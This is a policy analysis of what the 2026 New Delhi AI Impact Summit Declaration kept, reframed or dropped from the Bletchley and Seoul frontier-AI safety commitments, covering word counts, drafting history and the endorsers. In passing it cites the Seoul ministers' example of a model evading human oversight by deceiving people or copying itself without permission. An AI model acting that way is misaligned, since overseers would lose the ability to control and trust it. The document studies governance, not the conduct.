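# What the 2026 New Delhi AI summit kept of the Bletchley and Seoul safety commitments

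## The earlier summits and what governments promised at them

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers, technology companies and researchers discuss how to handle advanced artificial intelligence. The first four took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. A fifth should follow in Geneva in 2027. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments made a number of promises about the safety of the most capable AI systems. The New Delhi summit had a much longer guest list and focused mainly on using AI for economic and social development.

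The United Kingdom hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The UK also issued several papers in its own name as chair. Unlike the declaration, whose wording all the participating countries accepted, a chair's statement is the host's account of what a particular group of participants agreed.

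South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video link on the first day and adopted the short Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent as an annex. Ministers met on the second day and adopted the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. Sixteen AI companies signed their own pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two governments announced in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

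France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its scope was broader than that of the first two. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists trust in AI as one of five topics, along with others such as culture and the future of work. The summit produced a general statement that the United States and the UK declined to endorse. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, which *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes as the first in the Global South. The summit's main product was the AI Impact Summit Declaration, or New Delhi Declaration, released on 21 February 2026. By that day, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact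 Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

### Frontier AI, safety institutes and non-binding texts

Most of the Bletchley and Seoul promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration defines these as models whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in November 2023 is well behind it three years later, and a promise to test frontier models applies to whatever the leading developers have built most recently. The Bletchley countries also included some narrow systems, built for one kind of task, that could cause harm. The companies at Seoul left such systems out of their own definition, which appears at the end of the pledge in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*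 (2024), a copy from a public archive of AI governance documents.

A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests and studies advanced AI. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the UK launched one at Bletchley and the United States announced another over the same days. A safety institute's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. The UK institute's first task was to have evaluations ready for the models due in 2024. Several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names but still test models.

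None of the summit declarations is legally binding. States take on legal duties to each other when they intend to, usually through a treaty, which normally has clauses on how states join and when it takes effect. The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no such clauses, no complaints procedure and no penalty for a government that does nothing. Their verbs are "affirm", "resolve", "plan" and "look forward", often qualified by "as appropriate".

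Two days before the Bletchley summit, EU member states approved its text under the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments", according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023). The European Commission gave the Paris statement the same label. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also called the New Delhi text a nonbinding agreement. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is drafting conclusions about such non-binding texts. The chair of its drafting committee, Fife (2026), presented five of these conclusions in June 2026 in *Non-legally binding international agreements*.

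A government that breaks a promise of this sort faces embarrassment at most, and only if somebody notices. So the promises worth following are mainly stated promises to do something that an outsider could later check, and "commitment" here refers only to those.

Some participants at Bletchley wanted more than this, and the UK recorded their suggestions in the Chair's Summary. They suggested that existing voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course, and that developers might, in certain circumstances, have to prove a model safe before releasing it, with the model presumed dangerous until then. They also suggested that governments should perhaps test models early in training, and that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an off-switch that cannot fail. Participants agreed only to return to these ideas at later summits, so it would be unfair to hold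 New Delhi to them as promises.

### The seven promises

Most sentences in the Bletchley and Seoul documents are too general to check, but six of the promises below are specific enough. The first promise is too general to check, but it is the reason for most of the others.

1. Frontier AI could do very great harm. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU, among them the United States, China and India, recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They had in mind people misusing the models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and models acting against human intentions. Strictly speaking this is an admission and not an undertaking, since nobody has to do anything to keep it. An outsider can check only whether governments go on admitting it.

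2. Governments will have a part in testing frontier models before and after release. The source is a chair's statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It covers Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU, together with the leading developers. Tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". They also planned to invest in their own capacity for testing and, where this was safe, to share results with countries where a model would be in use. In its Chair's Summary the UK described all this more boldly as an agreement on "state-led testing", a phrase that is absent from the statement. The weaker reading is the safer one: each government would see to it, under its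 own laws, that somebody outside the company examines the models developed in its country.

3. There will be a shared scientific report. The countries at Bletchley "agreed to support the development of an international, independent and inclusive" report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries, as the UK announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The list of countries is that of the Bletchley Declaration with Mexico added, so both India and China are on it. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, and it was due before the next summit. At Seoul the ministers went further and resolved to "advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk", which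 made a continuing project out of what could have been a single publication.

4. Safety institutes will form a network. The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU supported networks of this kind in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The possible tasks included exchanging information about models and their risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building evaluations together. There is an earlier and looser version in the Bletchley Declaration, where all 28 countries and the EU resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research". The Seoul plan was more concrete and had far fewer governments behind it.

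5. Governments will work out where risk becomes severe. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, whose full text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds, that is, levels at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could cross such a line. A model might give meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. They set themselves "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK called this an agreement to develop shared thresholds. The ministers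 had signed up to rather less, a plan to collaborate and a hope of having proposals in time.

6. Companies will publish safety frameworks. This one belongs to the sixteen companies. Each was to publish, by the Paris summit, a document on how it would measure severe risks and keep them within limits, and each undertook in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The governments' share in it is smaller than people often assume. South Korea's science minister said that the government "warmly" welcomed the pledge, and the UK and South Korea had arranged it. The leaders as a group only "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" in the Seoul Declaration. One paragraph later they "welcome" their own Statement of Intent, so the cooler verb for the companies was probably a choice.

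7. The meetings will continue. "We look forward to meeting again in 2024", the 28 countries and the EU wrote at the end of the Bletchley Declaration, and elsewhere in the text they referred to "future international AI Safety Summits". South Korea and France had already agreed to host. The Seoul leaders in turn looked forward to the gathering in France. Nobody laid down a timetable beyond that, and in February 2025 Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, still described "an improvised sequence of summits" that needed a more formal structure. There is also some doubt about what exactly the countries promised. A further summit on AI keeps the promise if all that matters is that governments meet. If they promised to meet about safety, the agenda counts too.

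### Which of the promises India made

India joined more of these texts than its later role as host of a summit about development might suggest. It joined the Bletchley Declaration and the agreement on the scientific report, but was not among the participants in the chair's statement on testing. It did not sign the Seoul Declaration or the Statement of Intent, but a day after the leaders' session it signed the Ministerial Statement. Its name appears in both that text and the UK Government's list of signatories.

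Accounts of the summit series tend to overlook India's signature on the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Singh and colleagues, for example, list India among the notable omissions at Seoul, but it was absent only from the leaders' declaration. They also count nine countries behind that declaration when there were ten; their main text leaves out South Korea, the co-host. India's signature matters a great deal for this report because, through the Ministerial Statement, India took on the work on thresholds in full, along with milder versions of two promises it had not joined in their original form.

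The first of these is testing. The participants at Bletchley had recognised a role in seeing that external evaluations take place. In the Ministerial Statement, that role is only "promoting credible external evaluations", and only for models that could pose severe risks. The second is cooperation between institutes. The ministers planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets through their "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", which is much less than founding a network but concerns the same work. India thus supported promises 1, 3, 5 and 7 as written and weaker forms of 2 and 4. The promise on company frameworks is the only one missing from every text India signed at the two summits.

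China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and to the scientific report. Its representatives took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but China is not named on the Ministerial Statement or on either of the leaders' texts. Brazil and Ireland were also on the Bletchley list but not on the ministers' list, which added Mexico and New Zealand.

### Two questions about each promise

Anyone who wants to know what became of the seven promises has two things to look at, and the answers need not agree.

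One test of what the summit kept is the wording of the New Delhi Declaration. A promise counts as reaffirmed if the declaration mentions it by name or restates its substance. It counts as reframed if the declaration still covers its subject but changes its purpose, scope or strength, for example if a plan to test models for dangerous capabilities became a plan to make testing tools available. It counts as omitted if the declaration does not cover it, whether or not the work went on.

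The other is practice, meaning whether governments, institutes and companies continued to do what was promised. A declaration's wording is poor evidence of this. Dozens of governments have to accept the text, so a phrase can disappear because a few delegations dislike it or because the host has other priorities. An institute can test models without being mentioned in a communiqué, but it needs a budget and staff at home and cooperation from developers.

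Suppose thirty governments promise at a summit to publish a joint list of serious AI accidents every year. Two summits later, the host cares mostly about schools and hospitals, and the new declaration doesn't mention accidents. The promise counts as omitted, even if the small office that compiles the list still has its staff and publishes it every year, so that the governments are keeping their promise in practice. If the new declaration instead repeats the promise, it counts as reaffirmed, even if the office lost its funding a year ago and has published nothing since. If the governments write that they will collect "lessons from the use of AI", with accidents as one sort of lesson among many, the promise counts as reframed, whether or not the office still publishes the list.

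Governments have had at least one occasion to report on their own progress. The organisers of the Seoul leaders' session planned to ask a limited number of participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, according to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Without such reports, outsiders have to look for the results directly, which is easier when a promise has a date. Four of the seven had one: the first scientific report was due before the Seoul summit, the next meeting in 2024, and both the threshold proposals and the company frameworks in time for Paris. The promises on testing and on the network had no date, so the evidence for them is whether institutes were still testing models and working together when the delegations met in New Delhi, and whether they have continued since.

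## What the New Delhi Declaration kept, reworded and left out

The New Delhi Declaration reaffirms none of the seven promises. It reframes two, on government testing and company safety frameworks, and omits the other five. A few of these judgments are close, and most of the close ones depend on how one reads a single passage of about a hundred words.

The official text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the list of endorsers, is roughly 900 words long. It has a preamble and seven short sections, one for each of the summit's working groups: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. In each section, the signatories state why the subject matters and then "take note of" or "recognize" something the working group has produced, such as a charter, a set of principles or an online collection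 of tools. In UN drafting, "take note" signals neither approval nor disapproval.

The declaration contains almost no promises that an outsider could later check. The signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". It is hard to say what would count as breaking either commitment. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public (*Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found the declaration's language largely aspirational and traced much of it to earlier UN resolutions (*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*).

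### The passage on "Secure and Trusted AI"

Any trace of the Bletchley and Seoul commitments should be in the section "Secure and Trusted AI", the only one of the declaration's seven that deals with how far people can rely on AI systems. It opens by calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The governments at Bletchley also mentioned public trust, but they wanted safe AI mainly because they feared what unsafe AI could do. The New Delhi declaration drops this reason and justifies security by the greater benefits people get from technology they trust.

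The New Delhi signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". In the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK Government, the same governments had affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". The sentences are so alike that whoever drafted the later one probably knew the earlier one, but the later one is much weaker. "Risks" became "security aspects", which need not be harmful. The "actions to address them" disappeared, so the clause now calls only for understanding. "Especially urgent" became "remains important", although the models had become far more capable between 2023 and 2026. It is also unclear what the "security aspects" belong to, because the New Delhi clause can only refer to AI in general, whereas the Bletchley sentence closed a paragraph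 on frontier AI.

The signatories then "recognize the importance" of four things. They do not explain two of these, "security in AI systems" and "the adoption of technical solutions", any further. The other two have clearer precedents.

The declaration's closest reference to the company safety frameworks is the phrase "industry-led voluntary measures". The Seoul leaders had only noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but those were a specific document with sixteen signatories. The New Delhi wording is more approving but much vaguer. A voluntary measure could be a published safety framework, a reward scheme for people who report software flaws, or the statistics on AI use that thirteen companies agreed to publish at the same summit. The phrase also leaves the lead to the companies and mentions no duty for them. At Bletchley, governments had written that developers of frontier AI bear "a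 particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", and had encouraged them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Companies can be judged against that responsibility more easily than against voluntary measures that nobody has specified.

The signatories also recognise "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The Seoul Ministerial Statement was firmer. In the text published by the Australian Government, ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI in their own jurisdictions. The New Delhi text doesn't specify who should establish the frameworks, and their stated purpose is no longer to manage risk. The Bletchley countries had already favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, but they wanted it to weigh the benefits against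 the risks. The New Delhi wording replaces the risks with "the public interest".

The New Delhi Declaration kept one small phrase from Bletchley and Seoul. The frameworks should serve the public interest "throughout the AI's lifecycle", meaning from a system's design through its training to its use. At Bletchley, developers had to consider safety across the lifecycle, and in Seoul the ministers wrote "safety and security".

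The passage ends with the Trusted AI Commons, "a collaborative platform consolidating technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks used to compare models. The Commons is open to everyone, and users can adapt its contents to their own circumstances. It could help a hospital or a ministry check whether a model it has bought works in its own language. The signatories "recognize the development" of the Commons, which they call "voluntary and non-binding", but they do not undertake to build it, pay for it or use it. This is still slightly stronger than the wording for most of the summit's products. The signatories only "take note" of several of them, including the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, one of the summit's main results.

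### Does "secure, trustworthy and robust" mean safe?

The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The omission matters only if "secure, trustworthy and robust" means something different.

There is a decent case that the declaration's references to security and robustness cover much of what earlier summits called safety. The regulatory news service MLex, in *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), summarised the draft as being about "safe and trustworthy" AI, although the word "safe" does not appear in it. Official vocabulary had also changed, as Singh and colleagues point out. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name a few months later, but both went on testing models. A British official who signs a text about AI security may therefore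 have in mind much the same work that another official called safety in 2023. The Bletchley countries were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, which are both security matters in the ordinary sense. The Seoul ministers had also listed robustness against attack and manipulation among the factors to consider when assessing a frontier model's risk.

The case against starts with the phrase diplomats normally use, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on such systems by consensus in March 2024. The Seoul leaders used the same three adjectives and cited the resolution by title, and the Paris text uses the adjectives too. Writers who list both "safe" and "secure" presumably think the two differ. The New Delhi phrase keeps "secure" and "trustworthy", drops "safe" and adds "robust" at the end. IAPS believes the drafters were borrowing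 from UN resolutions. If so, they removed "safe" from the wording they borrowed.

The declaration also dropped "safe" and "safety" from names. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group behind this passage was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and had proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI", and it calls the platform, very probably the same one, the Trusted AI Commons. The omission seems unlikely to be chance, since it affects the adjectives, the heading and the name of the main product.

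There is also a difference of meaning. Security usually means protection against somebody, such as a thief, a hacker or a hostile state. Many of the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul involve an attacker, but others do not. The Bletchley countries worried about models acting against human intentions, and the Seoul ministers gave the example of a model that evades oversight. A perfectly secured system could still behave in these ways. "Trustworthy" could be stretched to cover a model that does not deceive its overseers, but nobody in New Delhi gave the word that meaning.

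Some official and expert readers also saw a change of focus. A document before the governing council of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, credits the declaration with guiding the framing of global AI governance "from risk to impact". The American think tank Brookings, in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), concluded that diffusion, adoption and development had replaced AI safety as the organising frame of the whole agenda.

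On balance, the second reading is stronger. "Secure" can replace "safe" when the danger is deliberate misuse, and governments that now use the word "security" for this work can sign the passage without conceding anything. But "secure" does not cover the loss of human control, the other danger the Bletchley countries had acknowledged.

### The verdict on each promise

| Promise | Nearest New Delhi wording | Verdict | Reason |
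|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier AI could do very great harm | "potential security aspects" | Omitted | No mention of harm, risk or frontier AI |
| 2. Governments will have a part in testing frontier models | "tools, benchmarks and best practices" | Reframed | Testing tools for whoever wants them; no role for governments and no particular models |
| 3. A shared scientific report | "deepening our understanding" | Omitted | No report or other joint assessment |
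| 4. A network of safety institutes | "best practices that all can access and adapt" | Omitted | No institutes, and no network concerned with safety |
| 5. Thresholds for severe risk | "appropriate policy frameworks" | Omitted | No levels of risk and no plan to define them |
| 6. Company safety frameworks | "industry-led voluntary measures" | Reframed | Voluntary company action remains; the frameworks and the pledge not to deploy do not |
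| 7. Further meetings | "look forward to continued cooperation" | Omitted | No further summit |

Promise 1 was the hardest to classify. It consists only of an admission of serious harm, and a reader who didn't know the history of the New Delhi text would not find such an admission there. Someone could argue that the phrase "potential security aspects" is what remains of the Bletchley admission, which would change the verdict to "reframed". The New Delhi text does keep, in weaker form, the neighbouring Bletchley sentence about the need to understand the risks.

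The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools, is only just related enough to governments testing models to count towards promise 2. The Bletchley countries had planned to develop "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" and public sector capacity. The Commons offers the metrics and tools but leaves out the public sector capacity. The purpose has also changed, from outside checks on the most powerful models to help for people who are already using a model or are about to. The Commons will probably be most useful for models well behind the frontier.

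Promise 4 is better classed as omitted than reworded, because it was about the safety institutes and the declaration leaves them out. In the section on science, the signatories take note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions". This network has a similar name to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it pools research capacity so that scientists in any field can make more use of AI. The Commons, a shared platform for benchmarks and best practices, is again a closer match. In the milder version of promise 4 that India signed in Seoul, ministers planned to share "best practices and evaluation datasets" through their institutes, and the Commons keeps that sharing in a changed form, without the institutes.

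Promise 6 is harder to classify than it looks. The New Delhi phrase contains none of the specifics the companies promised in Seoul, but it keeps the idea that companies should act voluntarily on security, and the signatories attach importance to it.

The declaration leaves out promise 7, to keep meeting. Its phrase "continued cooperation" refers to turning the signatories' aspirations into "concrete actions" for the three themes of the Indian summit, which governments can do without meeting. Governments can still keep the promise through the summit planned in Geneva.

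The Report's absence should count less against New Delhi than the other omissions, because the Bletchley Declaration did not include it either. A ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's records lists the Report beside the declaration as a separate result of the summit. Putting such matters in side documents therefore follows British practice. However, the ministers at Seoul included the Report, the institutes and the thresholds in their joint statement, so there was a precedent by February 2026.

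### Counting the words

Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. They do not state what they counted as a reference, but it cannot have been the phrase "AI safety", which occurs only four times in the Bletchley declaration.

The count below covers the body of each text, excluding titles, headings and participant lists. It includes "safe" and "safety" but not "safeguard". "Risk" includes the plural and compounds such as "risk-based", and "harm" includes "harmful". For Seoul, the count uses the leaders' declaration, as Singh and colleagues' figure does.

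| Word or phrase | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| of these, in the phrase "AI safety" | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| frontier | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| harm | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| take note | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

This rule gives the same count as three of Singh and colleagues' four figures. For Seoul, it gives 12 and they report 14, an unimportant difference that could come from counting the "safe" in the title and the word "safeguards".

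The other rows matter more because they show that most of the decline happened before New Delhi. The leaders had stopped writing about harm by May 2024, "frontier" had gone by Paris, and "risk" fell from 18 mentions to four and then to one. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because the Seoul leaders' declaration is shorter than the New Delhi text. This vocabulary had been disappearing for more than two years, so the last column alone could wrongly suggest that India removed it.

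The drop is steeper for India than the table suggests. The Seoul text that India signed, the Ministerial Statement, has a section on safety and uses "safe" or "safety" 25 times. Such counts are crude, though. One of the 25 uses is in "social safety nets" and six are in a single paragraph on safety institutes, while one of the 15 in the Bletchley Declaration is in the name of the future summits.

The New Delhi Declaration refers to danger less often than the earlier declarations did, and more often describes its contents as voluntary. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, three of them together with "non-binding". The declaration applies one or the other term to nearly everything the working groups produced, including a guidance note. The earlier declarations were no more binding, but they did not keep repeating the point. The repetition has no legal effect, but it may have made the text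 easier to sign for governments that distrust international rules on AI. Brookings took the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes formal global governance structures.

### How each declaration refers to the others

The Bletchley signatories had no earlier summit to cite and only looked ahead. Six months later, the Seoul leaders also looked ahead, but they wrote in the text published by the UK Government that they were "building on the work laid out" at Bletchley Park. They placed the summit series among other efforts, such as those of the UN, the G7 and the OECD. In the annex, a Statement of Intent that the UK Government published separately, they referred to Bletchley more specifically by acknowledging the chair's statement on safety testing. They also said they would coordinate their efforts and "report progress".

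The links to the earlier summits weakened in Paris. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has one paragraph on those summits. Its signatories "commend the role" of Bletchley and Seoul in advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but noting the commitments does not renew them. The paragraph still records that the earlier summits were about safety and led to commitments. The signatories also made a promise about one kind of risk, to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity".

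Otherwise the Paris Statement contains little on the seven promises. It has nothing on dangerous capabilities, government testing of frontier models, the Report or the safety institutes. It also has nothing on thresholds, for which the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals by then. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, complained in *The Paris Summit* that the declaration contained no substantial commitments to AI safety, even though the finished Report had just come out. The signatories looked forward to several "next AI milestones", including a summit in Kigali and an AI conference in China, but did not name the next summit in their own series.

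The text New Delhi inherited already lacked the first five promises. The New Delhi declaration also dropped the references to earlier summits and commitments, and it names no next host. Its only reference to outside work is the phrase "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", which could cover Bletchley, the UN, the EU's AI Act or a trade association. It doesn't name the UN or the OECD, which the Seoul and Paris texts both mention.

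When officials negotiate the next declaration, language from the last one will be the easiest to get accepted, because their governments have already agreed to it. A delegation in Geneva that wants to bring back thresholds or the safety institutes will have to cite the Seoul texts as precedent. The United States and the UK are unusual in having gone directly from the Seoul texts to New Delhi's, since neither endorsed the Paris Statement, which dropped most of the earlier language.

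### The draft of 10 February and what came before it

Summit declarations are usually finished before they reach leaders, and this one was too. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met, the secretariat of the EU Council sent a revised draft to the working party of national telecommunications officials. Apart from copy-edits and the endorsers' details, the draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is the text that India published on 21 February, including the phrase "potential security aspects". The editors corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "to fostering" to "to foster", changed "centered" to the British spelling and added a comma. They also deleted a placeholder for the number of countries and replaced a dummy list with the actual endorsers.

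A second version of the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 13 February, has the same wording as the 10 February draft. By then the Council described it as the declaration the European Commission was to endorse on the EU's behalf. So none of the omissions was a last-minute concession at the summit, unless someone there tried and failed to restore the missing words.

The declaration was due on 20 February but was still unpublished on the afternoon of the 21st, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The day before, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had spoken of a "huge consensus". He said more than 70 parties had signed and he hoped for over 80. Since the wording did not change after 13 February, the host was most likely waiting for signatures rather than settling a dispute over the text.

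The Paris text had a similar history. According to a notice from the Council of the European Union, EU member states completed their approval of it on 6 February 2025, four days before that summit opened. A day later the Council recirculated the text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025), with what it described as a minor update to the title. The EU had approved the Bletchley text two days before that summit. Anyone who wants to influence such a declaration has to do so weeks before the leaders arrive.

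The word "revised" on the February draft implies at least one earlier version. An entry for the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that the Commission told member states in mid-January that it meant to join talks on a declaration, and that the matter came before the working party on 22 January. The revised text followed less than three weeks later. The Indian working groups had started earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* mentions their "zero drafts", the rough first versions from which negotiators start. None of these earlier texts appears to be public.

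An earlier draft would help explain why "safety" is missing from the final wording. If a January version contained the word, someone later removed it, and comparing the drafts might suggest who. If it did not, the host planned the omission from the start. The draft of 10 February is consistent with both explanations. The renaming of the working group's Commons suggests a deliberate change at some stage, but does not show who made it or why.

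India's later conduct makes it unlikely that it simply disliked the word "safe". In July 2026 an Indian minister of state, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that India remained committed to an AI future that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). This is the usual UN formula, with "safe" back in first place. In September, seven months after the summit, leaders of the BRICS countries, a group that includes India, China, Russia and Brazil, also met in New Delhi and called for safety and security in their declaration, according to MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). MK, a columnist for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, objected that safety was only one item in a list with access, innovation and growth, but the leaders did include it.

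The Indian government may have left the word out to get other signatures, above all the American one. The European Policy Centre reports that in Paris the US delegation had objected to references to existential risk and to a role for the UN, and neither is in the New Delhi text. These omissions would also be consistent with a host that simply wanted to talk about development. The text shows what some ninety governments and organisations were willing to say together in February 2026, but not what any one of them wanted. It does not mention the Network or the Report, but that is no evidence that either had stopped working.

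## Who signed, and what the signatures show

Ninety countries, the European Union and one UN agency endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. They include nearly all the governments that made the Bletchley and Seoul promises. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it after turning down the Paris Statement a year earlier.

### The count

News reports give different totals for the endorsers, mainly because countries kept joining after the summit. On 21 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsers, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A copy on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 because it includes Bangladesh. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported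 that Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92. It adds Colombia, which appears out of alphabetical order after Croatia, possibly because it was inserted late.

| Total | Countries | Organisations | Names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 (21 February) | 86 | 2 | |
| 89 | 87 | 2 | Bangladesh |
| 91 (24 February) | 89 | 2 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
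| 92 (final list) | 90 | 2 | Colombia |

The two organisations, easily miscounted as countries, are the EU and IFAD, the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) makes this mistake in its headline, since only 89 of the 91 were nations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave "89 countries and the EU", which has the right number of countries but omits IFAD. Saying that 92 countries signed also overstates the number of countries by two.

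The EU and all 27 of its member states signed separately, so together they account for 28 of the 92 signatures. Brookings mentions only "several" member states among the endorsers.

### The governments that made the promises

Of the 28 countries that the UK Government lists under the Bletchley Declaration, 26 are on the New Delhi list, and so is the EU. Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley text later, also signed in New Delhi, bringing the total to 27 of 29. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the New Delhi list. The list includes all ten countries that took part in the Bletchley statement on testing and the Seoul plan for a network of safety institutes.

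Nigeria and Türkiye do not seem to have explained why they did not sign. They may not have refused, since India kept accepting signatures after the summit and New Zealand took almost a year to join the Bletchley text.

Nearly every government that made the first promises therefore signed a text that does not mention them. This is limited evidence of a change of mind, because the New Delhi Declaration doesn't cancel the earlier texts and some signatories saw it as continuing them. South Korea's science minister told the leaders' plenary on 19 February that the series was moving from the commitments made in Seoul to "tangible action and measurable impact", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). Austria's representative supported the declaration and called for AI to be "safe" in the same speech. But evidently none of these governments cared enough about the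 missing promises to withhold its signature.

Of the other 64 countries on the list, Mexico and New Zealand had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and 21 more are EU members whose governments had approved the Bletchley text through the EU. The remaining 41, among them Russia, Iran, Cuba and Ethiopia, had no part in the earlier promises. If the declaration had reaffirmed those promises, these 41 would have been making them for the first time.

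### The United States

The American signature seems at odds with what the head of the American delegation said at the summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said on 20 February that "We totally reject global governance of AI", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reported. He also said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). India published the declaration the next day, with the United States among its endorsers. Kratsios's remark was deliberate, since he had announced the theme to the other governments at the plenary on 19 February, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed it among the main points of his speech.

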